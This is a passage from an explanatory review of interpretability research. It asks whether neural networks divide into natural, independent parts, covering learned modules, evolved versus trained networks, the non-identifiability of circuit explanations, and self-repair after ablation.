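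With gradient routing, the researcher picks the regions. Meng, Tang and Wong (2026), in *CORTEX*, developed a method that learns them during training. It divides a model's matrices into groups of weights, such as those of one attention head, and compares the gradients from different domains:

1. If the domains push a group's weights in similar directions, the group moves towards a shared module.
2. If one domain has a large gradient that differs from the others', the group moves towards that domain's module.
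3. The shared module learns from all the data, and each specialised module learns mainly from its own domain.

The method keeps every connection. The researchers applied it to a small model with six artificial tasks, such as copying and adding, and to two larger Qwen3 models with six kinds of text, including code, law and biomedicine. They compared it with a version that kept a random assignment throughout. The table gives the increase in loss after removing a module.

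| Model | Assignment | Module's own domain | Other domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | Random | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 160M | Learned | 0.190 | 0.006 |
| Qwen3-8B | Random | 0.037 | 0.011 |
| Qwen3-8B | Learned | 0.156 | 0.011 |
| Qwen3-32B | Random | 0.030 | 0.010 |
| Qwen3-32B | Learned | 0.166 | 0.006 |

The damage is selective but modest. An increase of 0.156 raises perplexity, a measure of the model's uncertainty about each token, by about 17%, so Qwen3-8B keeps most of its ability in a domain after losing that domain's module. The shared module probably supplies the remaining ability. It also appears to help separate the domains by holding what they have in common. When Meng and colleagues trained the small model without a shared module, its accuracy fell from 97.6% to 95.6% and the other modules became less selective.

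Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, divided a dense layer of 512 neurons in an image classifier into four modules without using domain labels. For each image, only the module with the strongest activations stayed on. Two extra terms in the loss favoured a clear winner for each image and roughly equal use of the modules overall. Accuracy was 57.8%, against 58.8% for the plain network, and related categories shared a module about three times as often as expected by chance.

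The removal test gave less clear results. For each category, the researchers identified the module that most often had the strongest activations. They removed each module and compared the loss of accuracy on its own categories with the loss on all others. In the second of the classifier's three dense hidden layers, the gap was 11.0 percentage points with competition and 10.6 in the plain network. Removing whichever block is most active for a category will usually hurt that category most, even if the block is arbitrary. The evidence is better in the third layer, where the gap was 18 points with competition and 7 without.

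Another control kept the two extra loss terms but left all four modules on during training. The modules still came to favour different categories, but they worked poorly alone because each depended on the others. A module worked well alone only if the others were switched off during training.

### Built-in modules that don't specialise

Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, started with networks already divided in two. Each half was a recurrent module of 25 densely connected neurons that received a different handwritten digit. The network had to report one digit if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit if not. An ideal module would recognise its own digit and send the other module a single bit indicating whether that digit was odd or even.

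The researchers varied p, the fraction of possible connections between the modules that existed. For this design, the modularity score is

Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p))

Q is 0 when every connection exists and approaches 0.5 as the last ones disappear. At p = 0.11, Q is already 0.4, which is usually considered very modular, but the modules were only weakly specialised. Specialisation increased sharply only as Q approached its maximum.

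This may be because, with 25 neurons per module, p = 0.11 still leaves about 70 connections in each direction. Identifying one of ten digits takes fewer than four bits, so a few connections could be enough to pass on which digit it is. Counting connections is misleading here, as it was in premise 1 of the argument against natural parts.

Specialisation also depended on the task and the available resources. It was weaker when the two digits were often the same, and stronger when the modules had few neurons. If both modules saw both digits, they specialised mainly when neither was large enough to recognise both. Specialisation could change while the network was running, and in well-connected networks it fell as soon as the modules began to communicate. But all three of the study's measures depend on what information a module holds, and a module might hold information about the other digit without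 using it.

### The same picture from two networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence that wiring alone doesn't decide whether a network divides into meaningful parts. It compares pairs of networks with the same dense architecture and the same output. Each network draws one picture by taking a pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre and outputting the pixel's colour. The researchers could therefore display each neuron's values as a picture too, and see everything the neuron does.

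One network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked and letting the software mutate them. Over many generations, users arrived at a picture of a skull. The network that drew it had grown from a small one by gaining neurons and connections, so it wasn't dense. Kumar and colleagues rewrote it as a dense network that performs exactly the same computation. They then used gradient descent to train a second network, with the same architecture but random starting weights, to draw the same skull. The two pictures look identical.

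In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. Changing a single weight can open the mouth or make the skull wink. In the trained network, the two sides don't become symmetrical until the output layer, and changing any weight distorts the picture in a meaningless way. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation fractured and entangled. Fractured means it computes the same thing separately in several places, as Csordás and colleagues' network did when it learned addition twice. Entangled means things that should be independent affect each other.

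The choice of axes doesn't seem to explain the disorder. When the researchers changed the weights along random directions, the evolved skull still varied in sensible ways and the trained one didn't. They also found the same disorder in networks that used only ReLU neurons.

As in Patil and colleagues' experiments, ordinary training did not find an orderly solution that the dense network could represent. The comparison doesn't identify which difference between the two procedures matters. The evolved network grew step by step from simpler working networks, much as Simon's watchmaker Hora builds watches from stable subassemblies, but it also started out sparse, and people chose its ancestors. The evidence covers only three pictures, and none of the networks had to perform a task as varied as modelling language.

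Some evidence also favours dense wiring. When Kumar and colleagues ran gradient descent on the original sparse network's architecture, it failed to reproduce the skull. The extra connections may make the result less orderly, but they also seem to help training find a solution.

### The cost of wiring

Connections between neurons in a brain take up space and energy, and long ones take up more of both. Dense layers have no such constraint. Clune and colleagues argued in 2013 that the pressure to limit connections is a reason modules evolve, even if nothing selects for modularity itself. Béna and Goodman describe two later studies in which networks laid out in space became modular under a penalty on connections, but both studies needed an additional technique.

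Weight penalties are a partial equivalent in ordinary training, because they discourage large weights. But a dense layer has no distances, so the penalty on a connection depends only on its strength, not on which neurons it joins. Such a penalty favours fewer connections, whereas a penalty on distance would also favour local ones. This may be why Filan and colleagues' penalties often made the weights more uneven without arranging them into groups.

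### How much dense wiring explains

Dense wiring alone doesn't prevent separate parts, as the evolved skull and the modules in *CORTEX* show. Removing connections isn't enough to create them either. If it were, Zhang's pruned models would have had simpler circuits, and Béna and Goodman's modules would have specialised much sooner. The choice of activation function also matters. In Saha and colleagues' experiments, softplus networks kept two tasks in largely different neurons, while equally dense tanh networks didn't.

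Dense wiring could still make separate parts less likely. Gao and colleagues' models are the best evidence that it does, but their limit on nonzero weights also changes training, because it undoes part of every update and requires different learning rates. The sparse model was also trained with far more compute so that it would predict code as well as the dense one. Giving the dense model the same compute wouldn't isolate the effect of wiring, because the dense model would then predict better and might have learned different things.

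A more informative experiment would take a finished weight-sparse model, allow all the missing connections, and continue with ordinary training on the same text. The model would then have dense wiring but an orderly starting point. If its circuits stayed small, the disorder in ordinary networks would probably come from their random starting weights and the path training takes from there. If the circuits grew and merged, ordinary training would be breaking up existing parts. A version of this test that needs less compute would use gradient descent to teach the evolved skull network a slightly different skull, then check whether the network stays symmetrical inside.

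## Whether a network has one correct decomposition

An experiment like that assumes that a network has a definite set of parts for training to preserve or break up. Some of the earlier results make this doubtful. Sparse autoencoders with different random starts learn largely different dictionaries, and there are infinitely many ways to split a table of weights into rank-one pieces. If several decompositions of one network work, "natural" needs a stricter definition. Parts are natural if the network determines them, so that two researchers applying the same standards should find the same parts. Independence still means that changing one part leaves the others working as before.

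### Identifiability

Statisticians call a model identifiable if only one set of parameter values fits the data. Suppose the model is y = a·b·x, and y is always 6x in the data. The product of a and b must then be 6, but 2 and 3 fit as well as 1 and 6, so a and b are not identifiable.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, ask whether a network's behaviour has one correct explanation. They define an explanation as an algorithm and the place in the network where it runs. If two explanations of the same behaviour pass the same tests but differ in algorithm or place, the tests don't identify a single explanation. A difference only in the level of detail doesn't count, because both explanations can be true.

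Researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs, a and b, is 1. There is more than one way to build XOR from simpler steps. A program could check that at least one input is 1 but not both (the columns "a or b" and "a and b" below), or it could compute "only a" and "only b" and return 1 if either is true.

| a, b | a or b | a and b | only a | only b | XOR |
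|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network was small enough for Méloux and colleagues to run every possible circuit with the rest of the network deleted. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. For each one, they then looked for ways to read every neuron as a logic gate whose value always matched the neuron's activation. They found an average of 536 such readings per circuit, or 45,543 in all.

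Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that might hold its intermediate values. They tested candidates with interchange interventions, which copy a value from a run on one input into a run on another. For example, on the input (1, 0), "a and b" is 0 and the algorithm's output is 1. If we replace that 0 with the value from the input (1, 1), the output changes to 0. A group of neurons counts as holding "a and b" if copying its activations between runs always gives the same output as making the corresponding swap in the algorithm. They tried two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each.

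Larger networks had more explanations. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the search that started with algorithms. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

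These totals overstate the disagreement. Circuits that differ by one harmless connection count separately, and deleting everything outside a circuit is a lenient test, which the six pieces for "The princess lost" also passed. An adversarial test like the one in VPD would probably eliminate many of the 85. But two different algorithms passed the interchange test, even though it keeps the whole network running. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't resolve the disagreement either. Méloux and colleagues ask why an entirely different explanation should be rejected because it needs one more node.

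### Maps that can match any algorithm

An interchange test needs a map that says where in the activations each of the algorithm's variables is. Méloux and colleagues assigned variables to whole neurons, while other researchers allow rotations, as Saha and colleagues did for pairs of tasks. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any invertible function, however complicated. They proved that every algorithm for a task then matches every network that performs the task, under four further conditions:

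- The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- Every layer has activations that lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order.

Because the activations still identify the input, a complicated enough map can in effect look up the input, compute what the algorithm would do with it, and pick activations that lead to the required output. The match is perfect, but the map produces it by computing the algorithm itself.

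Sutter and colleagues learned such maps in practice. They used sentences like Li and Janson's about Mary and John, and an algorithm that chooses a name based on the order of the names. With nonlinear maps, the algorithm matched Pythia language models perfectly on interchange tests, even when the models had random weights and couldn't do the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's progress during training.

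Restricting the map to linear functions therefore makes the test informative again. Testing the map on sentences with names absent from its training data also helps, and even the nonlinear map failed on these. A map should work for any names if it has learned where the model stores their order rather than memorised particular cases.

The restriction to linear maps assumes that networks store their variables linearly, which a linear method can't confirm. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences are known exceptions. But according to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody had found a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable nonlinearly, so the assumption is reasonable for now. The restriction still doesn't make the explanation unique, since Méloux and colleagues found 159 matches without allowing any rotations.

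### Parts that compensate for one another

Self-repair is a more direct problem for independence. When researchers remove one component, later components often change what they do and make up part of the loss. Suppose one head adds 3 to the right answer's lead and a later head subtracts 1. If removing the first head makes the second stop subtracting, the lead falls by only 2, and the ablation underestimates the first head's contribution by a third.

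*Copy Suppression* (2023) traces the first known case of self-repair, in which some parts of a network compensate for the removal of others, to GPT-2 small. On sentences about two people, three "name mover" heads copy the right name to the output, and when researchers remove them, later heads compensate. Two of these later heads normally suppress the name that the model is about to predict. Removing the name movers leaves them less to suppress, and this reduced suppression accounts for 39% of the repair. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that removing a whole attention layer can make another layer compensate, even in models trained without dropout. This was surprising because dropout would explain why a network learns to cope with missing units. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) measured self-repair for individual heads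 on a million tokens of ordinary text. Pythia-1B partly compensated for the removal of many heads in its later layers.

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) studied four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judging whether statements were true. In each model, one or two MLP neurons carried more than half of the total effect on the verdict. They changed the values of these core neurons by degrees instead of just deleting them. Suppose a core neuron has the value 6 on a true statement and 2 on the matching false one. For the true statement, the dose λ is 1 at the normal value of 6, 0 at the midpoint of 4, and −1 at 2. Zero ablation, which sets the neuron to 0, is a dose of −2, so it pushes the neuron past its value for the opposite answer.

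For doses between 1 and −1, the contribution of a later unit to the verdict was close to a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the core neuron, and γ is a fixed slope. With own = 0.5 and γ = −1.5, the unit contributes −1 in normal operation and +0.5 when λ is 0. The unit responds to the core neuron in the same way throughout, and removing the core neuron's signal just removes the negative term. A researcher who compared only the two values might mistakenly conclude that a backup had switched on.

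Of 81 later units that the core neurons could affect, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero; 52 of these opposed the core neurons and 16 reinforced them. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the results at two other doses with a typical error of 9% of the unit's range. Ahmad and colleagues had chosen units that promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. They also tested only one task, apart from a check on GPT-2 small, where seven of ten heads followed the same rule.

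Ahmad and colleagues think this explains self-repair in general, but other evidence suggests it is only part of the explanation. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten heads from Pythia-410M one at a time. Suppression almost disappeared, as Ahmad and colleagues would expect, but separate backup heads also contributed more. Cutting only the direct link to these backup heads didn't reproduce their response, so the removal must affect them indirectly.

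If Ahmad and colleagues are right about most cases, the parts weren't independent even before the ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found a similar dependence without removing anything. In five of seven families of open models, each layer tends to undo some of what the previous layer just added to the residual stream. The two contributions had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, so if they have the same length, the second cancels about a fifth of the first. GPT-2 and Phi models don't show this pattern. Where it does occur, it appeared only later in training, so the architecture alone doesn't produce it.

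Training may also produce the backups. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes a theoretical result in which gradient descent on hierarchically structured data tends toward symmetrical solutions that spread predictive power over several components. If any one component is lost, the others can then compensate.

A component's importance has no single value when other components can back it up. If attention heads A and B can each supply the right answer, removing A changes nothing while B is present, but makes the answer wrong once B is gone. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) therefore measures a component's effect with a specified set of other components already removed.

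Some mechanisms seem to have no substitute. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) identified circuits for animacy, the distinction between living and non-living things, in four models. After the researchers deleted each circuit's connections and repeated the search, they found almost nothing that could replace it. This is evidence against a second, separate circuit of similar size, but it doesn't rule out a backup spread over many components or an alternative that shares connections with the deleted circuit.

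### One set of parts, several, or none

People who accept all of this evidence can still hold three different views about what a correct decomposition is.

The most ambitious view is that a network has one true set of mechanisms. Cammarata believes that these mechanisms are the network's legible building blocks, and parameter decomposition also assumes that there are mechanisms to find. On this view, Méloux and colleagues found thousands of explanations because their tests were too easy, and stricter tests would leave only one. The view would be weakened if two incompatible decompositions of the same network kept passing as the tests became harder. The pieces VPD finds vary a great deal between random starts, which is a warning sign. But none of those sets of pieces has passed a demanding adversarial test, so they may all be rough approximations to the same mechanisms.

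Anyone who holds this view also has to explain what makes the true mechanisms the true ones. *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) starts from the idea that circuits compete during training, much as organisms do under natural selection. It concludes that the theory can't leave circuit boundaries to be defined later, because its predictions depend on where they are drawn. It tentatively proposes working backwards from the intuition that circuits "live together, die together", by looking for things that training selects together and treating those as circuits. This would base the boundaries on how the network developed instead of on a researcher's preferences. The resulting units might still not match separate jobs. In the payroll program, `income_tax` and the code that reads timesheets are each useless without the other, so selection might well keep or discard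 them together.

A second view is that several decompositions are legitimate and the right one depends on its purpose. An engineer who wants to edit a model may need pieces of the weights, while an auditor may find learned features or neurons more useful. Méloux and colleagues point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics assume different basic quantities but make identical predictions. They suggest that explanations might only need to predict behaviour or help people control it. Even on this view, if two explanations predict different results for the same intervention, at least one is wrong. The view would look much weaker if one decomposition turned out to be best for editing, monitoring and prediction, including for uses nobody had in mind when choosing it. That would be hard to explain unless the decomposition matched some real division in the network.

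Finally, a network may have no complete decomposition much shorter than its list of weights. It could still contain some compact mechanisms, such as the six neurons that choose a vowel after "an", while the rest consists of thousands of small adjustments that follow no simpler rule. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) describes networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on algorithmic tasks. The largest that the Alignment Research Center thinks it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. Its researchers put substantial effort into the next one, which has 432, but didn't fully understand it.

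Hilton presents these networks as a challenge for ambitious interpretability, not as proof that short explanations don't exist, but the difficulty already appears at a few hundred parameters. If a short, complete account of the 432-parameter network correctly predicted its behaviour on new inputs and under interventions, that would show the third view doesn't apply to this network. Similar accounts of much larger networks would count against the view in general.
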